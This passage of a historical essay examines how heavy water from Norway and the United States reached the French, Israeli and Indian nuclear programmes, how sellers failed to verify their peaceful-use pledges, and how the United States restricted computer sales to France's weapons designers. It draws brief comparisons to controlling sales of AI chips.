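The Mazingarbe heavy-water plant exploded on 30 January 1972. Its towers held hydrogen and ammonia under high pressure, and its catalyst catches fire in air. Milhollin estimates that the plant had made at most 80 tonnes of heavy water, which would not have filled both Célestin reactors even at his lower figure of 120 tonnes.

Milhollin was right that Célestin I must have started up with foreign water, but his claim goes too far in including Célestin II, which could have held up to 21 tonnes of French water. In March 1969, Le Monde reported that Mazingarbe was to supply "a part" of the Célestins' needs. Some French water may therefore have gone into Célestin II at the start, or the CEA may have used it later to top up both reactors and replace borrowed stock.

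### Substitution

France may have kept its promise despite the surplus, because the CEA could have used the pledged American water only in civilian reactors and filled the Célestins with Norwegian water, which apparently came without such a pledge.

By Milhollin's figures, EL-1 and EL-2 had started on Norwegian water and needed about 11 tonnes. Aquilon, EL-3 and EL-4 needed at most 136 tonnes, which the 168 tonnes of American water covered with at least 32 to spare. That left about 129 tonnes of Norwegian water for which France had no civilian use, enough to fill both Célestins if they needed 120 tonnes.

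Without the American water, the same civilian reactors would have needed about 147 tonnes, slightly more than Norway had sold in total. France would have had to leave EL-4 empty, find another supplier or postpone the Célestins until Mazingarbe had been running for years. The American sales therefore helped the weapons programme even if every litre stayed in a civilian reactor. Milhollin made this point in his later talk for the Wisconsin Project, saying that the American water ran the civilian reactors and left the Norwegian water free for bombs.

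An inspector who checked that the American water was still in EL-4 would not have discovered any of this. A material balance can expose substitution because it counts all of the buyer's supplies, whatever the terms of each sale, so it has to include every supplier. If American officials had compared only their own 168 tonnes with the civilian need of 150, they would have found an excess of 18 tonnes, which could pass for a prudent reserve. Norwegian officials comparing their 140 tonnes with the same need would have found no excess. The surplus of 158 tonnes appears only when someone adds the two countries' sales. A company that knows only its own sales of AI chips has the same difficulty.

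One warning the United States could have noticed by itself was that France imported more American heavy water than its reactors needed. According to Foreign Policy, France imported 20 tonnes for EL-3 between 1956 and 1959, almost five times what the reactor needed to start, and another 16.5 tonnes for Aquilon in 1960. The two reactors together needed at most 21 tonnes, which left about 15 tonnes to spare. Goldschmidt gives a higher figure of 30 tonnes for the first purchase. However, the CEA was also planning EL-4 at the time, which would need far more than the surplus. For several years, a supplier cannot tell whether a buyer is preparing to open a large civilian reactor or hoarding for a secret one. The difference becomes clear only if the purchases continue after the civilian reactor is full.

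### The balance with Goldschmidt's figures

Goldschmidt puts Norway's postwar deliveries to France at about 100 tonnes, while Milhollin puts them at more than 140. Goldschmidt's five postwar contracts come to 106 tonnes, of which seven arrived before 1950 and the final 75 between 1962 and 1970. The two accounts differ by more than their totals suggest, because Milhollin has all 140 tonnes arriving by 1965. If the final 75 tonnes came in equal yearly amounts, Goldschmidt's contracts account for only about 57 tonnes between 1950 and 1965.

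The same assumption gives an estimate of how much Norwegian water France had when each Célestin started. If the 75 tonnes arrived evenly from the beginning of 1962 to the end of 1970, France received 8.3 tonnes a year. It would have had about 45 tonnes by May 1967 and 57 by the end of October 1968. Adding the 31 tonnes from earlier contracts and subtracting the 11 in EL-1 and EL-2 leaves about 65 tonnes for Célestin I in May 1967. That covers Milhollin's lower estimate of the amount needed, 60 tonnes, but not the higher one of 80. By the end of October 1968, the total available for both reactors would have risen to only 77 tonnes.

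The following table compares this result with the alternatives. It gives the author's calculation, in tonnes, and counts only Norwegian water.

| Source and assumption | Received by October 1968 | Left after EL-1 and EL-2 | Shortfall if the Célestins needed 120 | Shortfall if they needed 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milhollin, 1987 | 140 | 129 | none | 31 |
| Milhollin, later talk | 151 | 140 | none | 20 |
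| Goldschmidt, even deliveries | 88 | 77 | 43 | 83 |
| Goldschmidt, all 75 tonnes delivered early | 106 | 95 | 25 | 65 |

The last row contradicts Goldschmidt's statement that deliveries continued until 1970, but it sets an upper limit. By his figures, Norwegian water alone could not have filled both reactors by October 1968, regardless of when Norsk Hydro shipped it. Either the reactors also contained water from another source, or they held less than Milhollin thought.

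French production can explain part of the gap. Adding 21 tonnes from Mazingarbe raises the supply under even deliveries to 98 tonnes, 22 short of 120. Under early deliveries, the supply rises to 116 tonnes, and the remaining gap of four tonnes is smaller than the errors in the other figures. A smaller fill, which Milhollin's method does not rule out, could explain the whole gap. If each Célestin held 49 tonnes (about 0.25 tonnes per megawatt) instead of 60 to 80, Norwegian and French water would have been enough even if deliveries were evenly spread.

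The remaining possibility is American water. France had up to 32 tonnes more of it than Aquilon, EL-3 and EL-4 needed. Adding that to the 98 tonnes gives up to 130 tonnes, within the 135-tonne limit derived from Goldschmidt's total for the four reactors. Goldschmidt states that France, the United States and Norway together supplied those reactors, but this would also be true if American water had gone only into EL-4 and Grenoble.

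Whether France broke its pledge to the United States therefore depends on the disputed Norwegian figure. If Norway delivered 140 tonnes or more, the CEA could have filled the Célestins and kept all the American water in civilian reactors, unless the Célestins needed much more than 120 tonnes. If Norway delivered about 100 tonnes and the Célestins needed at least 120, some American water probably helped make tritium for weapons, which the pledge ruled out. The earliest American sales may have had looser terms that allowed this use.

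Milhollin accused France of misusing imports, but his high figure for Norway is France's best defence against the charge of cheating the United States. With that figure, most of the responsibility falls on Norway. The lower figure from Goldschmidt, the former CEA official, makes the defence harder.

Milhollin's later figures strengthen the case for substitution a little. In the Wisconsin Project talk, he put France's purchases at 151 tonnes from Norway and about 150 from the United States. The total hardly changes, but France would have had more unpledged water and only about 14 tonnes of American water to spare. He also said that all 151 tonnes of Norwegian water went into the Célestins. This can't be right, because he had written in an earlier article that EL-1 and EL-2 ran on Norwegian water.

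It is hard to choose between the two Norwegian figures. Goldschmidt goes contract by contract and could have missed one, but the gap is at least 35 tonnes. Milhollin had Norwegian informants, and 151 tonnes seems too exact to be a guess, although the talk gives no source for it. Norway's production is consistent with either figure. Levins puts its capacity at 20 tonnes a year around 1970, so the extra water would have taken about two years to make, and the Norwegian government puts the country's total production by 1987 at 440 to 450 tonnes.

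In Goldschmidt's version, the quantities at least nearly add up. After supplying Aquilon and EL-3, France would have had left 147 of the 168 American tonnes Milhollin counts, and after supplying EL-1 and EL-2 it would eventually have had 95 Norwegian tonnes. That makes 242 tonnes for four reactors, two of them military, that needed about 250. Mazingarbe could easily have made the other eight. On these figures, France bought roughly what its reactors needed and built up no unexplained reserve.

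### Célestin tritium and the hydrogen bomb

The Célestins' purpose is well established. In May 1980 the defence commission of the French National Assembly reported that the two reactors were making tritium, and the state nuclear company Cogema described the tritium as "used for thermonuclear armaments". Milhollin wrote in Foreign Policy that their tritium was "reportedly" destined for the first French hydrogen bombs, tested in 1968, and for France's first tritium-boosted missile warhead, but he gave no source. The later Wisconsin Project talk omits "reportedly" and presents it as fact that the Célestins made the tritium for the first French hydrogen bomb.

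Half of that claim must be wrong, because France tested its first thermonuclear device on 24 August 1968, two months before Célestin II started. Célestin I had been running for fifteen months by the time of the test. Irradiating lithium takes months and extracting the gas takes longer, but fifteen months was probably enough to produce the few grams that one device might use. Célestin I could therefore have supplied the test, but the dates alone don't show that it did.

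*The Real Story Behind the Making of the French Hydrogen Bomb* (Billaud and Journé, 2008) is an insider's account that points to a different bottleneck. Pierre Billaud directed the CEA's weapons-design centre at Limeil, near Paris, from 1962 to 1966 and was responsible for the second thermonuclear device that France tested in 1968. The designers chose lithium-6 deuteride, a solid compound of lithium-6 and deuterium, as the fuel. It needs no tritium from a reactor, because neutrons released in the explosion split the lithium-6 and make tritium inside the device, by the same reaction that takes place in a lithium rod at Marcoule.

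According to Billaud and Journé, the French lacked a way to make this fuel burn efficiently. The defence ministry had refused to pay for thermonuclear research, and the effort became urgent only in 1966, when President de Gaulle demanded a test by 1968. In April 1967 the engineer Michel Carayol worked out how radiation from a fission explosion could compress the fuel, but his colleagues took little notice. They took up his design that September, after the British weapons scientist William Cook passed on information that confirmed it. Billaud thought Cook's information saved one or two months. Billaud and Journé mention neither the Célestins nor a shortage of tritium.

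Their absence does not prove that the reactors were irrelevant. Billaud was a designer rather than a producer of materials, and parts of the history were still secret. The fission device that sets off a hydrogen bomb can contain tritium gas for boosting, and Billaud does not say whether the 1968 devices did. France had also tested combinations of fission with light elements in 1966, before either Célestin reactor was running. If any of those tests used tritium, the CEA must have got it from another reactor or another country. Milhollin's claim about the 1968 bomb is therefore possible but unsupported, and his more confident later version offers no new evidence.

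Milhollin's claim that the missile warhead used Célestin tritium is much stronger. Billaud and Journé write that the CEA's weapons branch was working mainly on fission and boosted fission weapons during these years. In May 1963 de Gaulle set a yield of 500 kilotons for the submarine warhead, and Limeil designed a boosted charge with enriched uranium to meet it. The submarines entered service in 1972 with boosted warheads and received thermonuclear ones in 1976. The yield matches the one Milhollin gives, and the timing fits, since both Célestin reactors had been running for more than three years by 1972. The work on boosted weapons also helps to explain why the CEA was already building two tritium reactors in the early 1960s, when the ministry would not fund work on a hydrogen bomb.

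The importance of the disputed heavy water depends on whether France needed both Célestin reactors to make tritium. Nuclear Weapon Archive puts their combined capacity at about 1.5 kilograms of tritium a year, and estimates that the French arsenal of around 2001 probably needed less than 200 grams a year. One reactor, producing 750 grams a year, could have supplied more than 180 new warheads annually at four grams each. The CEA seems to have had spare capacity, since the reactors were also making plutonium for weapons by the mid-1970s and ran alternately from 1991.

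Even on Goldschmidt's figures, Norwegian water alone could have filled Célestin I in May 1967 if the reactor needed no more than about 65 tonnes. The shortage that might have led the CEA to use American water arose only with Célestin II. If France did break its pledge to the United States in 1968, it probably did so for a reactor it could have done without and still had enough tritium.

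## Checking heavy water after delivery and enforcing promises

A seller with a peaceful-use pledge still had to find out whether the buyer was keeping it. After delivery, an inspector could measure how much heavy water was left, see where it was and test whether it had been in a reactor. The test relies on tritium, which builds up in heavy water inside a reactor. According to Milhollin's article in Foreign Policy, used heavy water contains about 1,000 times as much tritium as unused heavy water, even after treatment to remove the tritium. About 22% of the tritium remains 27 years after the water leaves the reactor, so even then it would contain some 200 times as much as unused heavy water.

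A positive tritium test shows that the water has been in a reactor, but not which reactor or what it was making. The test would have helped little in France, where the CEA ran both civilian and military heavy-water reactors, but it works well when a buyer claims never to have used the water. Israel could make that claim about 3.9 tonnes that it bought from the United States in 1963. American records gave the destination as a facility with the code RTSG, which in a 1977 list meant Dimona, Israel's plutonium-producing reactor in the Negev desert. A 1979 list gave Dimona a second code, and by 1987 RTSG stood for the Technion, an institute in Haifa. A tritium test could have shown whether the water had ever been in a reactor, but inspectors did not do one.

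### Why inspectors followed plutonium

In the 1980s inspectors from the IAEA and Euratom mostly tracked plutonium, because it goes into the bomb. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, all members except the five recognised nuclear powers give up nuclear weapons and put all their plutonium under inspection. If a country's plutonium inventory is complete, inspectors don't need to know which heavy water helped to make the plutonium.

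Inspectors who looked only at plutonium would not notice if a treaty member sent imported heavy water to another country without using it. They would also miss tritium production. Even perfect plutonium accounts at Marcoule would not have shown the tritium that was the Célestins reactors' main product.

In countries outside the treaty, such as Israel and India, the IAEA was supposed to track imported heavy water to keep it out of uninspected reactors. According to Foreign Policy, IAEA officials admitted that the agency had done almost no such inspection before the late 1970s.

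Suppliers read the peaceful-use pledge as covering plutonium made with the water, but it was less clear how much of that plutonium it covered. Milhollin thought a seller could claim a share of the plutonium at least equal to its share of the water. At Dimona, 21 tonnes from Norway and 3.9 from the United States would have given Norway a claim to about 84% of the plutonium. If France had secretly added 18 tonnes, his upper estimate, Norway's share would have fallen to 49%. *3 Scandals Oslo Must Put to Rest*, a 1988 opinion article in the International Herald Tribune, says the United States and the IAEA were stricter and demanded to see all the plutonium from any reactor that used controlled heavy water. This is the better rule, because a buyer cannot weaken it by adding unrestricted water.

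### Norway's rights in Israel

Norway's sale to Israel is the fullest test of a seller's rights, because Norway obtained the general pledge and the right of inspection that it lacked in France. On 25 February 1959, the two governments exchanged documents on the sale of 20 tonnes of heavy water. Israel promised to use the water peacefully and let Norway verify this, and the two sides could later transfer the inspections to the IAEA. The US Atomic Energy Commission's *Memorandum of Conversation with Norwegian Foreign Ministry* (1959) records a Norwegian official saying that Norway could end the agreement and the sale if Israel did not comply.

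Israel refused to let Norwegians check the water inside the plant, and Forland writes that Norway settled for the right to confirm its existence outside the reactor. If so, Norway could inspect the water only while Israel was not using it, which was a serious weakness. In the 1980s, however, the Norwegian foreign ministry said the right covered any facility where Israel used the water. Forland worked from the archives, so her narrower version is probably closer to what the negotiators agreed. She adds that even the narrower right went further than the IAEA's statute required at the time.

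The water came from Britain, which had bought it from Norway and no longer needed it. Noratom, a Norwegian company set up to export nuclear goods, bought it back and shipped it directly from Britain to Israel. This avoided the need for a Norwegian export licence, which might have become public and harmed a Norwegian fertiliser business in Egypt. Britain set no peaceful-use condition of its own. The Washington Times (2005) quotes a British civil servant who thought it would be "somewhat overzealous for us to insist on safeguards".

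Norway used its right to inspect the heavy water only once, in 1961. Freytag reports that Jens Christian Hauge, a former Norwegian defence minister, took two samples during a private visit to Israel. The water was still in drums and Dimona did not start until 1963, so the inspection came too early to detect any misuse in the reactor. Hauge also may not have been a neutral inspector, since Foreign Policy lists an unnamed former defence minister among Noratom's founders.

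Norway sold Israel another tonne in 1970 on the same terms. It did not ask about the water until February 1987. By then Mordechai Vanunu, a former Dimona technician, had described Israel's weapons work in a British newspaper, and Milhollin's Wisconsin Project had publicised Norway's inspection rights. Norway proposed an IAEA inspection. Israel replied that an inspection would be technically difficult and, JTA reported, that it lacked confidence in the agency's independence. It also argued that nobody could tell Norwegian heavy water from its other stocks. That was a reasonable objection to tracing particular litres, but Israel could still have shown inspectors 21 tonnes of heavy water, less losses, and the plutonium made with it.

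Norway made a formal demand on 30 September 1987, and Israel refused. A Norwegian technical team went to Israel in October but was not allowed to inspect anything. In April 1988 Israel offered to show about nine tonnes of heavy water, away from Dimona, without access to plutonium or a guarantee that the water was Norwegian. Negotiators initialled a compromise along these lines in June, but it failed when Kåre Willoch, who chaired the Norwegian parliament's foreign relations committee, opposed it. In April 1990 Israel agreed to sell 10.5 tonnes back to Norway instead of allowing an inspection.

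### The missing heavy water

Israel said that 10.5 tonnes were all that remained after operating losses. Milhollin put the normal loss for a reactor like Dimona at 0.5% a year. If all 21 tonnes had been in use for the 27 years from 1963 to 1990, this would have left

21 × 0.995²⁷ ≈ 18.3 tonnes.

Counting the last tonne only from 1970 hardly changes the result. For the stock to fall to 10.5 tonnes, Dimona would have had to lose about 2.5% of its heavy water a year, five times Milhollin's rate. Even at the 1% a year he considered normal for power reactors, 16 tonnes would have been left.

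The loss rate is uncertain because Vanunu's evidence suggests that Israel had raised Dimona's power from 24 megawatts to more than 100. This would have required a larger cooling circuit, which could leak more. But Israel's claims that about nine tonnes remained in 1988 and 10.5 tonnes in 1990 are hard to reconcile, because a stock that only suffers losses cannot grow. The 1988 figure was approximate, but an inspector with access to the reactor and its operating records could have resolved the matter.

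The buy-back probably did little to restrain Dimona. Milhollin estimated that the reactor needed 18 tonnes of heavy water to start at its original power. At his loss rate, Israel would have had only about 11 tonnes of Norwegian and American water left after the return, yet in a later Wisconsin Project talk he still called Dimona the main source of Israel's plutonium. Either the reactor needed less water than he thought, or Israel had another supply. Taking the water back would have been far more effective in the 1960s, before Israel had made enough plutonium for an arsenal and had had decades to find replacements. Norway also never got access to the plutonium, which Milhollin estimated was enough for about a hundred bombs.

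### The diversions to India

In the Indian case, the heavy water never reached the buyer's declared destination. Milhollin (1988), in *Germany's Heavy Water Laundry*, reconstructs how Rohstoff-Einfuhr, a West German company owned by the trader Alfred Hempel, bought 15.18 tonnes from Norsk Hydro in 1983. The company signed an end-use statement promising to use the water for peaceful research and not to re-export it to countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It also supplied a West German import certificate, which required it to bring the water into West Germany or get official consent to send it elsewhere. Based on these documents, Norway licensed the export of the water to Frankfurt.

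In December, while the loaded plane was waiting in Oslo, its pilot filed a new flight plan for Basel, Switzerland. Norwegian air traffic controllers approved it, although the transport documents still listed Frankfurt as the destination. In Basel the plane picked up 6.6 tonnes of Soviet cargo, most of it heavy water, and flew to Bombay via Dubai the same day. Norway confirmed the diversion only in the spring of 1988.

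Norwegian officials missed some warning signs. Rohstoff-Einfuhr usually bought only one or two tonnes a year. According to a report in Der Spiegel that Milhollin cites, the firm had named the West German research institute at Jülich as the destination, and Jülich had no need for 15 tonnes. A call to Jülich before the sale, or to Frankfurt afterwards, would probably have uncovered the scheme. The certificate required the importer to tell the West German authorities when the water arrived, but nobody seems to have followed up when no notice came.

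West Germany declined Norway's request to investigate. Rohstoff-Einfuhr said it had resold the water in Switzerland and produced a letter and a telex informing Norsk Hydro of the change, but Norsk Hydro could find neither in its records. West German officials said they had no evidence against the company's account and that their laws applied only if the water entered the country. Milhollin objected that the company had taken ownership in Oslo under a West German certificate and was bound by the certificate's terms. Even if the law was unclear, the government could have asked the company where the water had gone, but it refused.

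Hempel's company also found a way around quantity limits. In 1985 it imported 6.8 tonnes of Soviet heavy water through Zurich. Roland Timerbaev, a Soviet diplomat, later said that several companies had placed orders of 900, 950 and 700 kilograms, under the one-tonne limit that triggered controls, and then transferred the water to a single company. Each sale looked small to the Soviet exporter, although the combined amount could help to start a reactor.

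India's first reactor at Madras stood idle for almost two years for lack of heavy water. The Soviet Union would have supplied some, but only with inspections to keep the reactor's plutonium out of weapons. Such conditions from honest sellers delayed India until a middleman offered heavy water without them. *India Moves from Smuggling to Exporting Heavy Water*, published in the Wisconsin Project's Risk Report, cites an Indian auditor's calculation that the country made about 190 tonnes between 1978 and 1986. India's four uninspected reactors needed 600 tonnes.

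India has always denied receiving the Norwegian water. In Down To Earth's *Absurd charge*, P.K. Iyengar, who headed India's Atomic Energy Commission, says the country had plenty of heavy water at the time and no reason to steal any. The auditor's figures make this hard to accept for the mid-1980s, and Swiss aviation records show the flight plan to Bombay.

Iyengar also denied that India had received 12.5 tonnes of heavy water that Norway sold to Romania in 1986. Romania had promised not to re-export the water without permission, and in 1988 it would not say where the water was. Norway later obtained official Romanian records which, according to The Risk Report, proved that the water had gone to India. Iyengar questioned evidence from countries that he considered habitual violators of export rules. Romania's records are more persuasive than his denial because they were an admission against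 Romania's own interest, though they still deserve some caution.

He made a better point when he asked why the IAEA had not been inspecting Norwegian heavy water in West Germany and Romania. Both countries belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which inspectors tracked plutonium and paid little attention to heavy water. A smuggler could therefore buy heavy water through a treaty member and send it on before it had been used to make any plutonium for them to inspect.

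In 1992 Norway announced that it had no legal means to make India return the heavy water. Only the West German and Romanian buyers had signed the promises. A promise binds only the party that makes it, so a seller of heavy water or AI chips that deals with resellers needs a way to track the goods to the final user.

### Export restrictions and supplier lists

Norway responded by announcing a ban on heavy-water exports on 21 November 1988, according to the Wisconsin Project's timeline of the campaign, *Israel's A-Bombs and Norway's Heavy Water*. The ban took effect on 10 March 1989, with exceptions for peaceful research, medical and pharmaceutical uses, and international projects involving Norway. A foreign ministry spokeswoman quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1989) said the new law would let only tiny amounts leave the country. But Ny Tid, a Norwegian newspaper, found customs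 records showing that just over four tonnes were exported to Denmark in 2001.

For orders containing more than 10 kilograms of deuterium (about 50 kilograms of heavy water), the rules required an import certificate from the buyer's government, an officially certified end-use statement, or both. Rohstoff-Einfuhr had used much the same documents in 1983. The rules did not require anyone to confirm that the water had arrived. They reduced the risk mainly by limiting who could buy, and did little to improve checks on those who still could.

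International rules on heavy-water exports developed separately. The Zangger Committee, a group of countries that agrees which exports need safeguards under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, keeps a list that includes heavy water. The current version, in the IAEA's *Communication dated 13 November 2025 received from the Permanent Mission of Denmark* (2025), covers exports above 200 kilograms of deuterium atoms to any one country in a calendar year. Deuterium makes up about a fifth of heavy water by weight, so the threshold is roughly one tonne of heavy water. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an overlapping group of exporting countries, has the same threshold in its *Explanation and Comparison Table of Changes* (2023).

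An annual limit for each country is harder to evade than a limit on each order. If Timerbaev's three orders had gone to one declared country in the same year, they would have totalled 2.55 tonnes. A buyer can still stay below the limit by using front companies in several countries or buying from several suppliers that don't compare their sales. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *General license for the export of deuterium for nuclear end use* lets exporters work within the same limit without applying for individual licences. It allows shipments of up to 50 kilograms to most countries, with a maximum of 1,000 kilograms a year for each.

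For larger sales, the Zangger rules cover all the nuclear material that the facility produces, processes or uses, which settles the question of mixed water. Under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *NSG Part 1 Guidelines* (2023), a buyer that refuses substitute verification measures should let the supplier take the goods back. Norway negotiated a similar remedy with Israel in 1959, but Israel did not agree to return any water until 1990.

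None of these rules would have stopped France from using imported heavy water in the Célestin reactors to make tritium for weapons. The Zangger condition against use in weapons applies only to sales to countries outside the treaty that are not recognised nuclear powers. France is one of the five recognised powers, so the supplier would only have to obtain an assurance about re-export. The definition of nuclear material covers plutonium, uranium and thorium, but not tritium. A country selling heavy water to France today could demand a promise not to make tritium for weapons, but the Zangger list does not require one.

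### The cap on Iran's stock

The 2015 nuclear agreement between Iran and six other countries instead limited Iran's total stock of heavy water. Iran makes its own, so no foreign seller could attach conditions to it. The negotiators estimated that Iran needed 130 tonnes until it had rebuilt its reactor at Arak, and 90 tonnes afterwards. Iran had to offer anything above that for export. Compliance with the cap depended on how much heavy water Iran held, regardless of its origin.

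Iran reported its stock and production to the IAEA and allowed inspectors to monitor both. The inspectors found 130.9 tonnes in February 2016 and 130.1 tonnes that November, and both times Iran came back under the 130-tonne cap by shipping heavy water abroad. They found 131.5 tonnes in November 2019, after the United States had left the agreement and Iran had begun to breach other limits deliberately. The inspectors could detect an excess of about 1% or less, whereas estimates of Norway's deliveries to France still differ by at least 35 tonnes. But the monitoring depended on Iran's cooperation, and Iran ended the monitoring in February 2021, when it no longer gained enough from the agreement.

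### Why the sellers did not press

Norway had few rights to enforce in France, but it could still have asked for proof that France had kept its re-export promise. Forland writes that in the 1940s and 1950s Norway had no scruples about selling heavy water to friendly countries. Norwegian officials had not asked France for much, and they had no strong reason to ask for more once France had the bomb.

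The ministry did release one figure. According to the Wisconsin Project's timeline, Norway revealed on 2 November 1987 that it had sold France 150 tonnes, possibly free of controls. If this is right, it supports Milhollin's figure over Goldschmidt's and makes it more likely that France filled the Célestins without using pledged American water. But the timeline is a campaigner's summary, and ten years later Forland still put the total at about 100 tonnes.

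The United States had stronger rights. Milhollin argued that it could demand inspection of all the plutonium from EL-3 and EL-4, and could require France to reserve for peaceful use the roughly 130 tonnes of heavy water drained from them. No known document explains why it did not. The most likely reason is that France was an ally and an established nuclear power, so a confrontation would have damaged relations without preventing a new country from getting the bomb.

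American reluctance over Israel is better documented. *The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project* (Cohen and Burr, 2015) describes how senior officials at first lacked information. The June 1959 memo about the Norwegian sale stayed at the middle levels of the State Department and the AEC, and senior officials and the CIA did not see it until December 1960. By then American intelligence had concluded that Dimona was at least partly for weapons. President Eisenhower chose not to confront Israel. He had only weeks left in office, relations with Israel were good, and Israel had strong domestic support in the United States. Kennedy pressed harder, but Nixon eventually accepted Israel's nuclear status as long as it remained secret. When Norway demanded an inspection in the late 1980s, American officials supported it "in principle" but stayed out of the dispute. A public inspection of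 Dimona would have undermined the arrangement with Israel.

Norway knew even earlier what the heavy water was for. In August 1957 Randers wrote to Noratom's director that Israel needed it for a 40-megawatt "production reactor". By the time Dimona started, Norway also had a written right to inspect and a right to end the sale. It had enough information to justify an inspection but chose not to make one, so it failed in Israel mainly for lack of will. In the Indian case, Norway lacked information for more than four years, although a few telephone calls might have provided it. After 1988 the obstacle was West Germany's refusal to question its own company.

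Secrecy made it easier for Norway to do nothing. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute revealed the sale to Israel in 1979, but Norway's right to inspect remained secret and Norway did not act. The Wisconsin Project made that right public in November 1986, a month after Vanunu's disclosures. Norway asked Israel for an inspection three months later.

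## Controlling computers sold to the French atomic agency

The CEA also depended on American computers. American officials had relied on a promise of peaceful use for heavy water, but they eventually barred the CEA's weapons division from having the most advanced computers.

Weapons designers use computers to calculate what happens inside a device that destroys itself in a fraction of a second. A program divides the device into small cells and calculates how pressure, temperature and the flow of neutrons change in each cell over many tiny time steps. Smaller cells and shorter steps make the results more accurate but require far more arithmetic. According to CEA's *20 ans programme simulation* (2018), the calculations for the first French test in 1960 ran on early computers from Bull, a French company. A few years later the fastest computers were all American, so the United States had a near-monopoly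 on them, which it had never had on heavy water.

### The 1964 directive

On 20 April 1964 McGeorge Bundy, President Johnson's national security adviser, ordered departments not to help France develop nuclear warheads or the means to deliver them. The top-secret order, *National Security Action Memorandum No. 294* (NSAM 294), covered equipment sales and exchanges between companies, including those through third parties. Officials had to stop anything likely to help the French effort by "significantly affecting timing, quality or costs", and anything that would identify the United States as a major supplier. They were also not to restrict cooperation in other fields unduly.

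This test depended on what a sale would change, regardless of what the buyer promised to do with the goods, so it could have covered substitution. American heavy water that stayed in a civilian reactor still affected the timing and cost of French tritium if it freed Norwegian heavy water for the Célestins reactors. The AEC approved heavy-water exports, and its chairman was among those who received the order, yet by Milhollin's dates American heavy water continued to reach France until 1967.

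Officials soon had to apply the order to computers. In November 1964 the AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, wrote to Bundy about two proposed computer sales and a French request for 63 kilograms of uranium-235. Rusk, in *Letter From Secretary of State Rusk to the President's Special Assistant*, urged quick approval of the uranium. The AEC thought the amount would matter little to the French programme, and a refusal would have broken a 1959 agreement between the two governments. No such agreement covered the computers, and Rusk thought the issue was largely whether refusing them would hold back the French programme enough to justify interfering with trade. He also wanted to know how far the sales would make the United States look like a collaborator. He called the matter "complex and difficult" and put off a recommendation.

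Rusk's reasoning could lead to the odd result that the United States supplied a bomb material because it had promised to, but refused a machine that any large research laboratory might want. But he was right to ask whether France could easily do without the computers, because a refusal is only worth its drawbacks if the buyer cannot. Neither Norwegian nor American officials seem to have asked this about heavy water.

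### The refusal and the Debré–Fowler arrangement

The United States refused the licence, probably in May 1965. The computing historian Mounier-Kuhn (2013) gives that date in *Les supercalculateurs* and writes that the CEA had become interested in the large machines that Control Data and IBM announced in 1964. Control Data, a Minnesota company, made the CDC 6600, then the fastest computer in the world. *Les chaotiques débuts de la recherche informatique* (Beltran and Griset, 2006) dates the refusal of a CDC 6600 to May 1966. The earlier date fits the American documents better, because Rusk was already considering two computer sales in late 1964. The later date may refer to a second refusal, or to when the dispute became a public grievance. In May 1966 France was leaving NATO's integrated military command, and relations were already bad.

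In October 1966 the French finance minister, Michel Debré, and the American treasury secretary, Henry Fowler, settled the dispute in an exchange of letters. The United States lifted the embargo for the CEA's civilian side, which acquired a CDC 6600 in October 1967 and an IBM 360/91, one of IBM's most powerful computers, in 1968. The embargo still applied to the weapons division, known by its French initials, DAM.

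In *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff* (1975), the American officials Lodal and Sonnenfeldt wrote that Fowler had given two reasons for the bar: the existing policy in NSAM 294 and the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963. Members of the treaty promised not to test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space or under water, and not to take part "in any way" in such tests by others. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt saw little basis for applying this to the sale of a computer. Fowler's reading was easier to defend in 1966, when France was testing in the atmosphere, than in 1975, when it had begun to test underground. Even so, his reading would have stretched the treaty to cover almost any equipment that a weapons laboratory could use.

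The arrangement restricted use much more clearly than Norway's 1956 heavy-water contract, which required only that the CEA be the user. But it separated two parts of the same agency, and work could easily move between them. Heavy water has to be moved between reactors in drums, whereas a designer could have taken a program on tape to a civilian computer centre and returned with the results, while the machine stayed where the Americans had agreed it could be. The centre's records might show who had used the machine and for how long, but not necessarily for what purpose, since both reactor engineers and bomb designers use programs that follow neutrons through matter. Neither Lodal and Sonnenfeldt nor Mounier-Kuhn mentions any American right to inspect the computers or their records.

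There is no documented case of French weapons designers running their work on the civilian machines. The most suggestive evidence is the abstract of *The Beginnings of Computing Activities at the Atomic Energy Authority, 1952-1972* (Amouyal 1990), which lists the IBM Stretch, the IBM 360/91 and the CDC 7600 among the computers that the CEA bought for "both civilian and military nuclear research". The 360/91 was supposed to be purely civilian. However, the phrase describes the purchases as a group, so it would be true even if each machine had done only civilian or only military work.

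The designers could in principle also have rented time on a large computer outside the CEA, but there is no evidence that the weapons division did so. Such machines were becoming common in France while American officials were trying to keep them from this one user. Mounier-Kuhn counts 148 large computers in the country in 1969, more than in any other country except the United States. Control Data alone had 32 machines there, seven of them from the same series as the 6600.

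### The effect on the weapons programme

The refusal probably did little to delay the French hydrogen bomb. Billaud, the former head of the design centre at Limeil, writes that his staff already had powerful American computers, including an IBM Stretch, the fastest computer before the CDC 6600. He thought the real obstacle was that they had no idea how to burn the fusion fuel, and that a faster computer would only have sped up calculations on the wrong designs.

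Billaud's own account suggests that computing mattered more than this summary implies. In June 1965, a month after the probable date of the refusal, the head of the centre's fusion branch asked for all the available computing power to write a new simulation code, which he believed was the only sure way to solve the problem. Billaud would not give up the centre's other tasks and eventually removed him. With a second large machine, the centre might have been able to do both. Some scientists at Limeil did not share Billaud's view and thought that the existing codes were wrong or inadequate.

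Computers also helped produce the missing idea. Billaud and his colleague Luc Dagens ran simulations in 1965 that showed how strongly the yield depended on the fuel's starting density and temperature. Early in 1967 Joseph Crozier, an engineer at the centre, noticed an effect in some of his computer results that he could not explain. His colleague Bernard Lemaire recognised it as compression by radiation, which led to Carayol's design that April. A laboratory without good computers might have taken longer to notice the effect. But the designers found it before the CEA received its first CDC 6600, so they did not need that machine.

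The designers settled on Carayol's scheme in September 1967 and then needed detailed simulations to prepare the devices for the tests of August and September 1968. A faster computer would have helped with these simulations, and the civilian CDC 6600 arrived in October 1967. Billaud writes that he made most of the choices for his own device using hand calculations, which other teams then checked with full simulations. Any help from the civilian machine would therefore have come late and could have saved weeks or months rather than years.

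Billaud has reason to stress ideas over machines, since one of the crucial ideas was his. But he blames the long delay mainly on the defence ministry and does not list the American refusal as a cause. If the United States wanted to slow France down, it restricted an input that the designers already had enough of. It came closer to its other aim of not being seen as a major supplier of the French bomb, although the Stretch at Limeil was American too.

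### Plan Calcul

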